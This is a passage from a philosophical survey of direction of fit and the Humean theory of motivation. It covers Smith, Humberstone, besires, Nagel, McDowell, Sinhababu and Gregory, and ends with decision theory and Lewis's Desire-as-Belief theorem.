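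Sobel and Copp also consider the view that a belief that p tends to disappear in the presence of some state with the content that not-p, whatever kind of state that is. This would not distinguish beliefs from other states. Intentions would fit the description, since a new desire not to visit Paris tends to remove an intention to visit Paris, and an intention is arguably not a belief. Desires would fit it too, since someone who becomes thoroughly content with never having seen Paris will tend to stop wanting to see it.

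The circularity matters less if we define beliefs and desires together, as Lewis proposed. In his example, a detective can describe X partly by what X did to Y, and Y partly by what Y did to X, without arguing in a circle. Sobel and Copp accept that functionalism may be true, but they think beliefs and desires would then differ in many ways, such as the inferences they enter into, rather than in a single contrast of direction. *Group belief and direction of fit* describes another way to loosen the account, which requires only that a believer's states meet the norms of evidence to a sufficient degree. Fred could then have one or two stubborn beliefs about the weather, as long as he responded reasonably well to evidence elsewhere.

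Smith leans towards the richer kind of functionalism. Frost reports that in a footnote Smith recommends speaking directly about "patterns of dispositions", because talk of direction of fit is often too loose. Milliken's *In a Fitter Direction* (2008) goes further, arguing that philosophers should abandon the metaphor because it oversimplifies what beliefs and desires do.

A Humean can respond this way, but doing so weakens the suggestion that beliefs and desires are opposites, because patterns of dispositions can combine in many ways. As Frost points out, Smith has not explained why a single state could not both disappear when the evidence counts against it and dispose a person to act. Many of Smith's opponents think moral beliefs are states of this kind.

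### From tendencies to standards

Fred's belief about the weather does not respond to the clouds, but perhaps it should. This suggests that direction of fit concerns the standards that apply to a state rather than how the state actually behaves.

In 1992 Lloyd Humberstone proposed that these standards come from the person's own intentions about her beliefs and desires. He wrote the two directions of fit as follows, where B stands for believing, W for wanting, ¬ for "not", and the stroke for "given that":

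- **Belief:** Intend(¬Bp / ¬p)
- **Desire:** Intend(p / Wp)

The first formula describes someone who intends not to believe p, given that p is false. The second describes someone who intends p to come about, given that she wants it. On this view, Fred has a belief about the weather because he intends not to be wrong about it, even if he carries out that intention badly.

The formula for desire is too strong, because someone who is trying to give up smoking may badly want a cigarette and have no intention of getting one. Frost notes that Humberstone recognises the problem and says "intend" is not quite the right word, but that he does not supply a better one. Frost also finds the account circular. An intention is itself a state that the world must fit, so Humberstone explains direction of fit using a state that already has one.

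Humberstone's account has further drawbacks for Humeans. Smith counts magpies and great white sharks as agents with beliefs and desires, but it is hard to believe that a shark has intentions about its own beliefs. Humeans who think action requires only desires and beliefs about means could hardly accept that every desire depends on an intention. They could keep Humberstone's two standards without claiming that the person's own intentions set them, but they would then have to explain where the standards come from.

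Nick Zangwill treats the standards as part of what beliefs and desires are. In his 1998 account, as Sobel and Copp describe it, a state is a belief that p only if the perceptual experience that p would make the state rational. A state is a desire that p only if the state by itself would make it rational to intend to bring p about. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, raises a problem for Humberstone similar to the standard objection to Smith, and then also defends a normative account. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's definition, on which to desire that p is to be in a state that gives you a subjective reason to make p the case if it is not already. A subjective reason is, roughly, a reason that depends on how things are from the agent's point of view.

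Both accounts allow for stubborn beliefs and fickle desires, because people often fail to do what they have reason to do. But Sobel and Copp think both accounts get the order of explanation wrong. Murder is wrong because of what murderers do, and its wrongness is not what distinguishes it from other killings. Similarly, they argue, certain standards apply to beliefs because of what beliefs already are. Defenders of normative accounts could answer that some things are what they are because of the rules that apply to them. A piece of wood is a bishop in chess because of the rules for moving it, not because of its shape. The example of murder does not show whether beliefs are more like murders or bishops in this respect.

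Another objection from Sobel and Copp is harder to avoid. Zangwill has to say which experiences make a belief rational, and the driver's experience of a puddle does not make it rational to believe that the road is wet. If he says that she must take her experience to be accurate, he needs the notion of belief again.

It is also hard to find a standard for desires that matches the one for beliefs. Platts felt the need to write "crudely", and Frost suggests why: there is no moral sense in which the world should change to satisfy someone who wants to commit murder out of curiosity. Gregory's definition is weaker, since a subjective reason need not be a good one all things considered. But it still implies that desires, by definition, give people reasons of some sort. An opponent of instrumentalism might well deny that the radio man has any reason to switch on another radio.

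### States with both directions of fit

To show that desire is a separate kind of state, Smith must also show that no belief could have a desire's direction of fit. Otherwise a moral belief could set someone's goal by itself. Philosophers call a state with both directions of fit a **besire**.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith calls the idea of a besire "just plain incoherent". As a belief, a besire that p would have to disappear when p appeared false, but as a desire it would have to persist in the same circumstances, and no state can have both tendencies.

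Few people who believe in besires think that a besire has both directions of fit towards the same content. Holton considers the belief that racism is wrong. This state responds to evidence about whether racism is wrong, and it disposes the person who has it to reduce racism, not to make racism wrong. The two directions of fit therefore concern different contents. Danielle Bromwich made the same point in 2010 about the belief that adultery is wrong, which might dispose someone to be faithful and to condemn adulterers. Smith's argument shows at most that one state cannot have both directions of fit towards the same content.

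Law argues that a normative account does not rule out even that. Suppose someone offers you a vast sum of money if you can believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you manage to believe it. The evidence gives you reason to drop the belief, and the money gives you reason to keep it. These reasons do not contradict each other, because they are of different kinds. Law thinks evidence sets the standard for beliefs, while prudence and morality set the standards for desires, so a single state could be subject to both kinds of standard.

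Avery Archer's 2015 account of direction of fit is friendlier to Smith. He defines direction of fit by the kinds of inference an attitude can take part in. Beliefs can serve in classically valid arguments, and he thinks attitudes with the other direction of fit cannot. On these definitions, no attitude could have both directions, which rules out besires. But suppose the belief that racism is wrong serves in valid arguments and also disposes a person to oppose racism. Archer can deny that this belief has a desire's direction of fit, but it would still motivate her, and the Humean theory of motivation would be false.

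Smith's argument requires "direction of fit" to do several things, and no single meaning seems to do them all. If it refers to dispositions, having a goal plausibly involves having the right direction of fit, since people with goals are disposed to pursue them. But a belief could then have that direction too, provided that the two directions have different contents. If "direction of fit" refers to standards, it captures what is wrong with Fred's belief and with the detective's record. But a person can fall short of a standard, so a state can give her reason to act without moving her. Archer's definition separates the two directions, but it is unclear why having a goal should consist in having an attitude that cannot be used in valid arguments. Smith's best option is probably to stay with dispositions and look for another argument against besires.

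### Is the conclusion trivial?

Holton warns that the move to "pro-attitude" could reduce the Humean theory to the truism that whatever gets people to act is a desire. He does not think Smith intends this. When Smith considers a state that has both directions of fit, he does not simply call it a desire, so he must think that desires have features that such a state would lack. It is then an open question whether every action comes from a state with those features. Holton gives compulsive behaviour and intentions as possible exceptions.

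Smith's three premises support only the trivial version, or something very close to it. They show that a person who acts for a reason has a goal, and "desire" is just Smith's name for whatever state constitutes having that goal. In the café example, a woman notices that a man by the door is cold. Someone who thinks her belief that she ought to help him sets her goal can accept all three premises and add that this belief is therefore also a desire in Smith's sense. To rule this out, Smith needs the claim that no state has both directions of fit, and his argument for that claim fails.

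The argument does establish the more modest claim that a state that only registers how things are, such as the belief that the café is open, cannot be the whole of anyone's motive, because it specifies nothing to aim at. But many opponents of the Humean theory make their claim about a special kind of belief, such as the belief that an action is wrong. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply published in *Mind* in the same year as Smith's paper, argues that he neither identifies the central issue between the two sides nor settles it in favour of the Humeans.

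The claim that a desire lies behind every action would not be trivial if desires also involved pleasure, displeasure and effects on attention, as Sinhababu describes. But direction of fit does not support this richer claim, because a state could set a goal without any of these further features. Evidence for it would have to come from psychology.

Holton thinks that what remains of Smith's case against besires is an appeal to simplicity. If we can explain what people do with beliefs and separate desires, we don't need a third kind of state. This is a reasonable consideration, but its weight depends on whether people can really have the relevant beliefs without the motivation. As Law describes the Humean position, someone who learns that the building is on fire will be motivated to leave at once, but only because she has a separate desire, such as the desire not to burn. We can easily imagine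 someone who lacks that desire but believes just as firmly that there is a fire. It is much less clear that someone could be fully convinced that adultery is wrong and not be moved at all. Humeans say that this is possible, and some of their opponents say that such a person would not really be convinced.

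## Whether a belief can motivate without a prior desire

Beliefs other than moral convictions also seem able to motivate people without a prior desire. Philippa Foot, in a passage that Pigden quotes, mentions a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. He may not be hungry now, and he may feel no desire for tomorrow's dinner. A belief about the future seems to motivate him to go.

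In *The Possibility of Altruism*, Thomas Nagel uses cases like this to try to show that if beliefs about our own future wants can move us, beliefs about other people's wants can too. A selfish person would then be making some sort of mistake, rather than merely lacking a desire that kinder people have.

### Acting today for a desire one will have tomorrow

Nagel's opponents think that only a person's present desires give him reasons to act. In *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, MacIntosh (2001) lists the consequences of this view that Nagel found absurd. A shopper might have no reason to buy food that he knows he will want later. He might have reason to prepare for something that he expects to have reason not to do when the time comes. He might also have reason to do something today that he will have reason to undo tomorrow.

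In one of Nagel's examples, someone suddenly wants to become a policeman when he turns 35. He does not expect the desire to last, or his circumstances at 35 to give him a reason to join the police. If present desires give reasons, he has a reason to start preparing. Nagel thinks a sensible person would treat the desire as a nervous symptom and try to get rid of it.

Humeans can reply that the shopper has a relevant present desire not to go hungry tomorrow. They need desires about the future to explain prudence. But the would-be policeman also has a present desire about the future, so Humeans cannot dismiss his desire just because it is about the future. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) discusses a similar case, a short-lived desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow, and argues that Humeans can account for both prudence and desires like this one.

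Nagel's own solution is that reasons are timeless. If the shopper will have a reason to eat tomorrow, he already has a reason to make sure there is food. Nagel thinks that someone who denied this would be treating his future self as less real than his present one.

MacIntosh replies that a desire can justify actions only while the person has it. Demanding more prudence than a person's present desires support would, he says, disrespect the reasons the person has now. He also thinks that a rational person's aims cannot conflict over time in the ways that worry Nagel, because someone who already has aims should adopt new ones only if doing so serves the old ones. This second claim seems more plausible for aims that people adopt than for appetites such as hunger, which people do not acquire by reasoning.

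The argument so far is about what the shopper has reason to do. Even if he has a reason to buy food regardless of what he wants now, he might still be unable to act on it without a desire. Nagel treats this desire as he treats the desire for future happiness. He thinks it follows from the fact that the thought of tomorrow moved the shopper, and that it need not have helped to move him.

Pigden thinks this is a bad argument. If John is a son, it follows that he has or had parents, but they still played an active part in producing him. Likewise, if the shopper acts on his belief, it may follow that he wants to avoid hunger, but only because nobody can act on such a belief without a desire that helps to cause the action.

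Perhaps Nagel meant only that Humeans cannot prove their theory from the meanings of words. Pigden agrees with that conclusion, for a different reason. He takes a desire to be the basis of a set of dispositions. If the shopper wants to avoid hunger, he will also tend to accept a dinner invitation or look in the freezer when he thinks that would work. We can conceive of someone who goes shopping because of his belief but has none of these other tendencies. He would be very strange, though, and our being able to conceive of him does not show that such people exist.

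Real shoppers do have the other tendencies, so they have desires in Pigden's sense. Nagel could accept this and say that the belief about tomorrow produced all these tendencies, though it is not clear that he would. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* calls his text ambiguous about what motivated desires are, and quotes his remark that an agent's desires will often be "motivated exactly as the action is". If the desire is real and helps cause the shopping, the question becomes where it came from.

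### What remains after Smith's reply

Michael Smith thinks Nagel misdescribes his own position. On Smith's view, a belief may rationally explain a desire but cannot motivate one, because a belief does not embody a goal. When people call a belief "motivated", they usually mean that someone holds it because he wants it to be true, as in wishful thinking. That is quite different from believing something because it follows from what one already believes.

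Smith makes the same complaint about Christine Korsgaard's argument that nobody can rule out beliefs as motives without first working out what reason requires. Korsgaard thought that if reason required people to want to help whenever they believed they could give someone what he wants, that belief would be a motive. Smith replies that the belief would explain the desire to help, but the desire would be the motive.

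He denies that this is only a point about words, because explaining something by a motive means citing a goal, while explaining a conclusion by its premises does not. Still, Nagel gets most of what he wanted from this reply. If believing they will be hungry tomorrow would make anyone thinking clearly want to buy food, then reasoning can change what people do without starting from anything they already want.

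It is hard to tell from examples whether a belief ever motivates someone without a prior desire. Nagel describes someone who realises that her heel is causing the pain in a man's gouty toe, and so wants to move her foot. Her belief may have produced this desire by itself, or she may have worked it out from a standing desire to see other people's desires satisfied. The same uncertainty arises if she is too angry to care about the man's toe and does not want to move her foot. Her anger may have stopped the belief from having its proper effect, or it may have removed the standing desire. Smith thinks ordinary talk about desires favours neither account, and he leaves the issue open until there is a better general theory of practical reasoning.

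*Desire, Judgment, and Reason* (2007) describes a position that Nagel identified but did not adopt. On this view, all motivation involves desire, but desires are not simply given before reasoning begins, and people can assess them rationally. Someone who holds this view can agree with Humeans that desire is present in every action, but will still disagree with them about whether reasoning that starts only from beliefs can end in a new desire.

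### Three claims about moral judgement

This disagreement matters most in ethics. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith sets out three claims that seem plausible separately but inconsistent together:

1. Moral judgements express beliefs about objective matters of fact.
2. If someone judges that an action is right, then, other things being equal, she has some motivation to do it.
3. Motivation requires a desire as well as a belief about means, and beliefs and desires are "distinct existences", so that having one never guarantees having the other.

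Suppose the woman in the café judges that it would be right to close the door for the man who is cold. The first claim implies that her judgment is a belief, and the second implies that she must have some motivation to close the door. But the third implies that she could have any belief without the desire that motivation requires.

Non-cognitivists reject the first claim. They think that someone who calls an action wrong is expressing an attitude such as disapproval. This explains why moral judgements motivate, but it makes moral discussion harder to explain, because people call moral judgements true or false and use them in questions and conditionals, as they do with judgements about the weather.

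Externalists reject the second claim. They think moral judgements motivate only people who also care about doing what is right, or about something else that morality protects. On their view, the woman could be quite certain that she ought to close the door, yet not care whether she does. Nagel and John McDowell reject the third claim, because they think a belief about what matters can motivate without an independent desire.

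Smith tries to keep all three by weakening the second. As Strandberg (2024) explains in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, Smith says that someone who judges an action right either has some motivation to do it or is practically irrational. He analyses the belief that an action is right as, in part, the belief that one would want to do it if fully rational. Someone who believes this but lacks the desire has incoherent attitudes. A rational person who has the belief therefore also has the desire, but only the desire motivates.

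Smith also needs fully rational people to agree on what they want. Otherwise, what is right would vary with people's existing desires. Strandberg doubts that Smith has shown that coherence makes moral judgements both motivating and objective. One reason for doubt is that two people with different desires might each be perfectly coherent.

Strandberg also considers a simpler way to reconcile the claims, but rejects it as an account of Smith's claim. On this proposal, we don't call a belief a moral judgement unless the right motivation accompanies it, just as we don't call a woman an aunt unless she has a niece or nephew, although nothing in her own nature ensures that she has one. Strandberg objects that if moral judgements motivate people only if they are rational, the explanation should lie in what people are judging, not in a rule about when to use the word "moral".

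### The virtuous person and the listless one

McDowell's alternative, in "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978), starts from how a virtuous person sees a situation. When she sees that a man needs help, she sees his need as calling for action. McDowell thinks nobody could share her view and see no reason to act. We can say that she wants to help, but this desire is "consequential", meaning that we ascribe it to her because we take her view of the facts to explain what she does. On his account, anyone who saw everything she sees would have this desire too.

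Pigden finds no argument in McDowell's paper for this treatment of desire except Nagel's, which McDowell endorses. The criticism about sons and parents therefore applies to McDowell as well. If helping does require an independent desire, a callous person could see everything the virtuous person sees and remain unmoved. Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell in *Moral Reasons* (1993), treating all desires as consequential. Pigden points out that Dancy does not claim to argue directly for this view, and that he too relies on Nagel.

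If the virtuous person's view is a belief and also gives her a goal, it is a "besire", a state that is both a belief and a desire. Such states may be coherent, but if the belief and the motivation are one state, it should be impossible to lose one and keep the other.

People appear able to lose the desire to do something while still believing that they ought to do it. In "Desiring the Bad" (1979), Michael Stocker described how tiredness, illness, apathy or despair can drain someone's motivation without changing her view of what is good. A woman who becomes depressed might stop visiting her sick father, yet still say that she ought to go, give the same reasons as before, and correct anyone who said that the visits did not matter. The simple Humean explanation is that she has kept the belief and lost the desire.

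McDowell could reply that she no longer sees her father's situation clearly, even though she describes it as she used to. This may be true of some depressed people. But if the only evidence that her view has changed is that she has stopped visiting, no case could count against McDowell. Hume's calm passions raised the same difficulty for the Humean view.

Dancy has a better answer, which is that a state can motivate by itself on some occasions even if it doesn't motivate on all of them. A dry match will light when struck, and the fact that a wet one won't doesn't show that dry matches need a further ingredient. Similarly, depression might stop the woman's belief from having its usual effect. Accepting this answer means giving up the idea that anyone who shares the virtuous person's view must be moved by it, but one can still say that the belief needs no help from a desire in ordinary circumstances.

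Depression does not clearly favour the Humeans either. If Swartzer's patients were right that they still cared about what they could not get themselves to do, depression can also stop a desire from having its usual effects, so Humeans must allow for interference too. Listlessness is strong evidence that moral judgements do not always motivate, but much weaker evidence that a separate desire supplies the motivation when they do.

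### No new desires without old ones

Smith's version of the Humean theory allows beliefs to produce desires through reasoning. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, thinks a theory that allows this hardly counts as Humean. If beliefs could produce desires this way, reason would be far more than the slave of the passions, since it could "raise an army of new desires to oppose them". He therefore supplements his Desire-Belief Theory of Action with the principle that reasoning can change a desire only if some desire is among its premises ("Desire Out? Desire In!").

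Under the Desire-Belief Theory, every action requires a desire but may not require a belief. If someone simply wants to move her hand, it is odd to suppose that she must also believe that by moving her hand she will move her hand. Sinhababu leaves open whether every action requires a belief. But he denies that action requires any further state of will or intention, because he wants to explain action with as few kinds of mental state as possible.

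"Desire Out? Desire In!" rejects Smith's solution to the moral problem. On Smith's account, a woman who concludes that she would want to visit her father if she were fully rational may come to want to visit him as a result. Her belief is about what she would want, but she doesn't reason from any desire she already has. Sinhababu thinks Smith reconciles the three claims only by using too weak a version of the third.

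He defends both principles only as truths about human beings, but this is enough for his purposes in ethics. Suppose that moral judgements are beliefs and that they necessarily have the power to motivate by themselves. If no human belief has that power, no human being has ever made a moral judgement, which is absurd. So anyone who holds both views must show that the Humean theory is false of actual people, not just that it could have been false.

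Some philosophers have tried to show by example that a belief can motivate without a prior desire. In *Impartial Reason* (1983), Stephen Darwall describes Roberta, who has grown up comfortably and given little thought to poverty. At university she sees a film about the hardships of textile workers. It shocks her, and she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks that learning about the workers could have been enough to give her the desire to help, without any earlier desire from which it derives.

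A Humean can say that Roberta already wanted people not to suffer, but that nothing had aroused the desire. In Sinhababu's account, vivid images arouse desires, so if she had this desire, we would expect the film to upset her much more than a table of wages would. He argues that Humeans explain the emotions in cases like this better than their opponents do, and he extends the argument to the feeling of obligation that some writers had taken as a sign of motivation without desire.

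The emotions are evidence, but they do not show when Roberta acquired the desire to help. The film may have convinced her that the workers' suffering mattered, and this conviction could have produced both her dismay and her desire. Even if she would have been just as upset on seeing the film a year earlier, it would not follow that she had the desire all along, because she might only have been disposed to form it on learning the facts. Sinhababu therefore faces the difficulty that Smith found in the example of the gouty toe, which is that a standing desire and a disposition to form one can lead to the same behaviour.

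Other examples concern how people deliberate. Sinhababu discusses John Searle's case of someone who acts against her better judgement, Fred Schueler's case of deliberation, and T. M. Scanlon's case of "bracketing", in which someone sets a consideration aside instead of weighing it. For instance, a tennis player who has decided to play to win does not weigh each good shot against her opponent's disappointment. Opponents of the Humean theory think that deliberation structured in this way requires judgements about reasons. Sinhababu thinks that Humeans can explain it more simply through desires and their effects. Since desires direct attention, the player's desire to win may keep her mind on the ball and away from her opponent's feelings.

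This seems plausible when she happens not to think about her opponent, but less so if she notices his disappointment and judges it irrelevant. The Humean could add a desire to play the game properly, and there is often independent evidence for one. Without that evidence, adding desires to fit each case would lose the simplicity that is supposed to favour the theory. Sinhababu also argues against Korsgaard that if choosing an aim were enough to make it motivate, people could choose the aims for which they act, and they cannot.

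### Desires as beliefs about reasons

In a post about his 2021 book, both titled *Desire as Belief*, Gregory (2022) agrees that only desires motivate but denies that desires are distinct from beliefs. He thinks that to desire something is to believe that you have a normative reason to bring it about. On his view, a woman's desire for coffee is her belief that she has a normative reason to get some.

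In *Desire as Belief*, Gregory treats a desire as a belief about having a reason to act. A review of the book in *Mind*, also titled *Desire as Belief*, explains this view by comparing desire with disbelief. To disbelieve that the café is open is to believe that it is not open, so nobody thinks that disbelief is a third kind of state alongside belief and desire. Similarly, Gregory takes "desire" to be another name for a belief about reasons. Such a belief is correct only if the person really has the reason, and it disposes her to act on it, so it has both directions of fit.

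He speaks of reasons rather than goodness because people can apparently want what they think is bad. David Velleman's example is Satan, who desires evil because it is evil. Satan may still think he has reasons to pursue it.

One of Gregory's two main arguments combines premises usually held by opposing sides. Humeans say that only desires motivate, while their opponents say that people's beliefs about their own reasons can motivate. If both are right, Gregory argues, those beliefs must be desires. He allows that they sometimes fail to motivate. A soldier may judge that he has most reason to charge the enemy and feel no motivation to do it, because the belief only disposes him to be motivated. The same explanation applies to the depressed daughter.

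The reviewer doubts that someone who accepts the second premise has to accept the first. Cassandra asks Kunal whether he wants to help at a soup kitchen. Kunal says that he is exhausted and doesn't much want to, but that he has most reason to help, so they should go. His belief about his reasons seems to move him more than any desire does. Gregory's general reply to such cases is that people often say they have no desire to do something when they mean that they want not to do it. A man who says he has no desire to get out of bed may still want to get up for the sake of something else. But Kunal doesn't deny that he has some desire to help, only that it is his main reason for going. The reviewer thinks Gregory's theory might still be preferable overall because of its simplicity.

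Gregory's other argument is about what makes actions rational. If Linda believes that she has a reason to visit her father, that belief makes it more rational for her to visit him, though a stronger reason might outweigh it. Desires seem to do the same thing. If Vernon wants a milkshake and Jordan does not, it makes more sense for Vernon to get one, even if they would enjoy it equally. Gregory thinks the best explanation for this similarity is that desires are beliefs about reasons. If a desire were only a disposition to behave, that would explain why it causes an action but not why it makes the action rational.

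A common objection to Gregory's view is that dogs want things but have no beliefs about reasons. Gregory replies that a state counts as a belief about reasons because of the role it plays, such as responding to reasoning about means and to beliefs about what is good. Most animals have states that play only part of this role, so he says that they have something like desires. This is a serious drawback, since it breaks the continuity between human and animal wanting that Smith's account of agency preserves.

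People also want things they think they have no reason to pursue. The reviewer imagines someone hot and thirsty who sees a vat of creamy red paint. It looks like a strawberry smoothie, one of her favourite drinks, and she feels strongly drawn to it. She knows that it is paint, that it would taste awful, and that she has no reason to drink it. On Gregory's view, if she wants to drink it, she also believes she has a reason to.

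Gregory can say that people often hold inconsistent beliefs. Gregory (2021) notes in *Alex Gregory's "Desire as Belief"* that a belief can be "recalcitrant", persisting after the person rejects it on reflection. Someone may sincerely say that women and men are intellectual equals and still find himself acting as if they were not. This could explain a smoker who decides that cigarettes have nothing to offer but keeps wanting one. It is a less convincing explanation of the woman's attraction to the paint, because she is no more inclined to infer anything from that attraction than we are to infer that a ventriloquist's puppet is really talking.

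Gregory could instead deny that she has a desire. He distinguishes desires from appetites such as thirst, which he identifies with bodily feelings. But besides feeling a dry throat, she is attracted by how the paint looks. The reviewer would call this attraction a desire in which it merely seems to her that she has reason to drink the paint, just as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

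Gregory objects that desires, unlike appearances, can be rational or irrational. He also claims that his view better explains how desires respond to evidence. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, argues that Gregory overestimates how far desires respond to evidence, and that a view on which desires involve a perception-like appearance of value explains their response better. The paint example supports McCormack on this point, since all the woman's evidence is against drinking the paint and she is still drawn to it.

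If desires are beliefs, as Gregory holds, reasoning can produce them in the way it produces other beliefs, which contradicts Sinhababu's "Desire Out? Desire In!". Gregory adds that many desires are neither clearly intrinsic nor clearly instrumental. Most people want to be healthy without having decided whether they want it for its own sake. Someone can settle this by thinking about it, and Gregory infers that reasoning can change desires of every kind. A Humean might answer that such a person is only discovering what she already wanted, or that other desires guide her thinking.

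Desires also vary in strength, and Gregory explains a strong desire as a belief that one has a weighty reason. The reviewer is uncomfortable with what this implies about someone who strongly wants a latte and only weakly wants to spend the money on food for a homeless person. Gregory's view suggests that, other things being equal, it is rational for her to buy the latte. He can answer that if she thinks the homeless person's need is the weightier reason, she wants to buy the food more, however much she craves the latte. But this makes the strength of her desire depend on what she believes, and David Lewis argued that, in decision theory, degrees of desire cannot follow degrees of belief in any such simple way.

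## Belief and desire as numbers: decision theory and Lewis's theorem

Lewis's argument depends on a way to measure how strongly a person believes or wants something. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, Frank Ramsey devised a way to work out both from what the person would choose.

It is difficult to measure belief and desire from choices because every choice depends on both. If a woman stays at her desk instead of walking to the café, she may doubt that it is open, or she may not want coffee very much. Ramsey's solution was to start with something she believes to degree one half. Suppose that she prefers coffee to tea and does not care in itself how a coin lands. We offer her two bets, one that gives her coffee on heads and tea on tails, and one that does the reverse. If she is indifferent between them, she must think heads and tails equally likely, since otherwise she would choose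 the bet that gives her coffee on the more likely side.

We can then use the coin to measure her desires. Let coffee at the café have a utility of 10 and a wasted walk a utility of 0. These two numbers are arbitrary, like the numbers a thermometer scale assigns to the freezing and boiling points of water, but once we choose them, her preferences determine the rest. Anything she likes exactly as much as an even chance of the coffee or the wasted walk has a utility of 5. Anything she likes exactly as much as an even chance of something with a utility of 5 or the wasted walk has a utility of 2.5, and we can find other utilities in the same way. Suppose a cup of tea at her desk turns out to have a utility of 4.

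Her utilities now reveal her other beliefs. If she is indifferent between the tea and setting out for the café, her degree of belief p that the café is open must satisfy 10p + 0(1 − p) = 4, so p is 0.4. The sum on the left is the **expected utility** of the walk. In general, the expected utility of an action A is:

EU(A) = Σ P(s) × u(A, s)

Here s stands for each way things might be, P(s) for how probable she thinks it is, and u(A, s) for how much she values the result of doing A in that case. If she is 60 per cent sure that the café is open, the walk has an expected utility of 6 and she should go. If she is only 30 per cent sure, it has an expected utility of 3 and she should have the tea. The formula makes precise the idea that motivation grows with both the strength of a desire and the apparent chance of satisfying it.

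Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), assigned both kinds of number to propositions, so that a person can believe to some degree that it will rain and also want it, to some degree, to rain. He calculated the **desirability** of a proposition as an average:

V(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × V(A & Sᵢ)

The Sᵢ are mutually exclusive possibilities that together cover every case, and P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of Sᵢ given A. Suppose someone is looking forward to a match. She thinks that if it rains, there is a 3/4 chance that the organisers will cancel the match and a 1/4 chance that it will go ahead in the wet. Cancellation has a value of −8 for her, and a wet match has a value of 4. The desirability of rain is then (3/4 × −8) + (1/4 × 4) = −6 + 1 = −5.

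*Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) reports Leonard Savage's suggestion to Jeffrey that this number measures how welcome the news of A would be. Someone who is almost certain that she will survive the day would hardly be excited to hear that she will, but she would be devastated to hear that she won't.

### What a representation theorem proves

Ramsey's procedure works only if a person's preferences are consistent. If she prefers coffee to tea, tea to water, and water to coffee, no assignment of utilities can match her preferences. A **representation theorem** states that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, there is a probability function and a utility function such that she prefers one option to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The conditions are demanding, and typically require her to compare every pair of options, however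 bizarre.

The theorem shows that we can describe such a person as if she were multiplying probabilities by utilities, but not that she has two states inside her that correspond to these numbers. In 2000 Lyle Zynda illustrated this by multiplying each of a person's probabilities by 9 and adding 1. The resulting numbers run from 1 to 10 and break the laws of probability, since the numbers for "it will rain" and "it will not rain" now add up to 11. But they fit all the same preferences if we also change the rule for combining them with utilities. The usual description is simpler, but her preferences alone do not show that it is the true one.

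Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief* that different assignments of probability and desirability can fit the same preferences in Jeffrey's theory, even if we keep his rule and insist on genuine probabilities. Suppose that one assignment gives "the café is open" a probability of 1/2 and a desirability of 1, and "the café is closed" a probability of 1/2 and a desirability of −1. We can multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + V/2, where V is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same amount. This preserves every preference as long as every desirability is above −2, but the probability that the café is open rises to 3/4. Preferences among propositions therefore do not always determine even how confident someone is.

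Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011 that representation theorems cannot establish what degrees of belief and desire are, or that people ought to maximise expected utility. Real people's preferences often violate the theorems' conditions, so the theorems do not apply to those people. An interpretationist may not mind that the theorems only describe agents as if they maximised expected utility, because she thinks that having beliefs and desires consists in fitting such a description well enough. A representationalist needs further evidence about what goes on inside the agent, and also inside a language model when researchers fit utilities to its choices.

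The theorems also take preferences as given, whatever produces them. Williams (2010) points out in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that the formalism leaves open whether certain beliefs sometimes play the part of desires. We therefore cannot defend the Humean theory of motivation just by observing that decision theory uses two functions.

### Lewis's theorem

Lewis (1988), in *Desire as Belief*, starts with a philosophy department that must hire either Meane or Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but he is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe it would be good, all things considered, for him to get the job. Your belief seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis replies, much as Hume did in appealing to calm passions, that some desires are warm and others are cold, and that you had a cold desire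 to hire the best candidate.

An opponent can accept that you had this cold desire and say that it just *was* your belief about what would be good. Lewis uses decision theory to test this suggestion. Suppose for simplicity that things are either good or not good, and that desirability runs from 0 to 1. Let A° be the proposition that A is good. The **Desire-as-Belief thesis** is that for every proposition A, any rational person satisfies:

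V(A) = P(A°)

She must satisfy this equation whatever she learns. Lewis adds a premise, now known as **Invariance**, that learning A does not change how desirable A is. Williams explains why this seems to follow from Jeffrey's formula. V(A) is an average over the possible worlds in which A is true. When someone learns A, she rules out the other worlds, which did not contribute to the average. As long as each world keeps its value, the average stays the same.

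Let P_A and V_A be her probabilities and desirabilities after she learns A. Then:

1. P(A°) = V(A), by Desire-as-Belief.
2. V(A) = V_A(A), by Invariance.
3. V_A(A) = P_A(A°), by Desire-as-Belief again.
4. P_A(A°) = P(A° | A), because that is how a Bayesian updates her beliefs.

So P(A°) = P(A° | A), which means that A and "A is good" must be probabilistically independent and remain so whatever she learns.

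Evidence can easily destroy this independence. Suppose you missed the department's meeting. You think there is a 1/2 chance that Meane got the job and a 1/2 chance that it would be good if he did, and you take these to be independent. You then meet the dean, who knows everything relevant and is always truthful. She says, "Either they've hired him or they should have."

| | Before the dean speaks | After |
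|---|---|---|
| Meane got the job, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane got the job, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane did not get the job, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane did not get the job, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability that it would be good for Meane to get the job has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, but the probability that this is good *given* that he got the job is still 1/2. By Desire-as-Belief, the desirability of his getting the job is now 2/3. If you then learn that he got it, the desirability must fall to 1/2, but under Invariance, this news cannot change it.

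This simpler proof is from Lewis's *Desire as Belief II* (1996). His 1988 proof allows for evidence that makes a proposition more or less likely without making anyone certain whether it is true. As such evidence shifts, the probability of A° changes linearly, but the desirability of A is a ratio of two quantities that each change linearly, so the two stay equal only in trivial cases.

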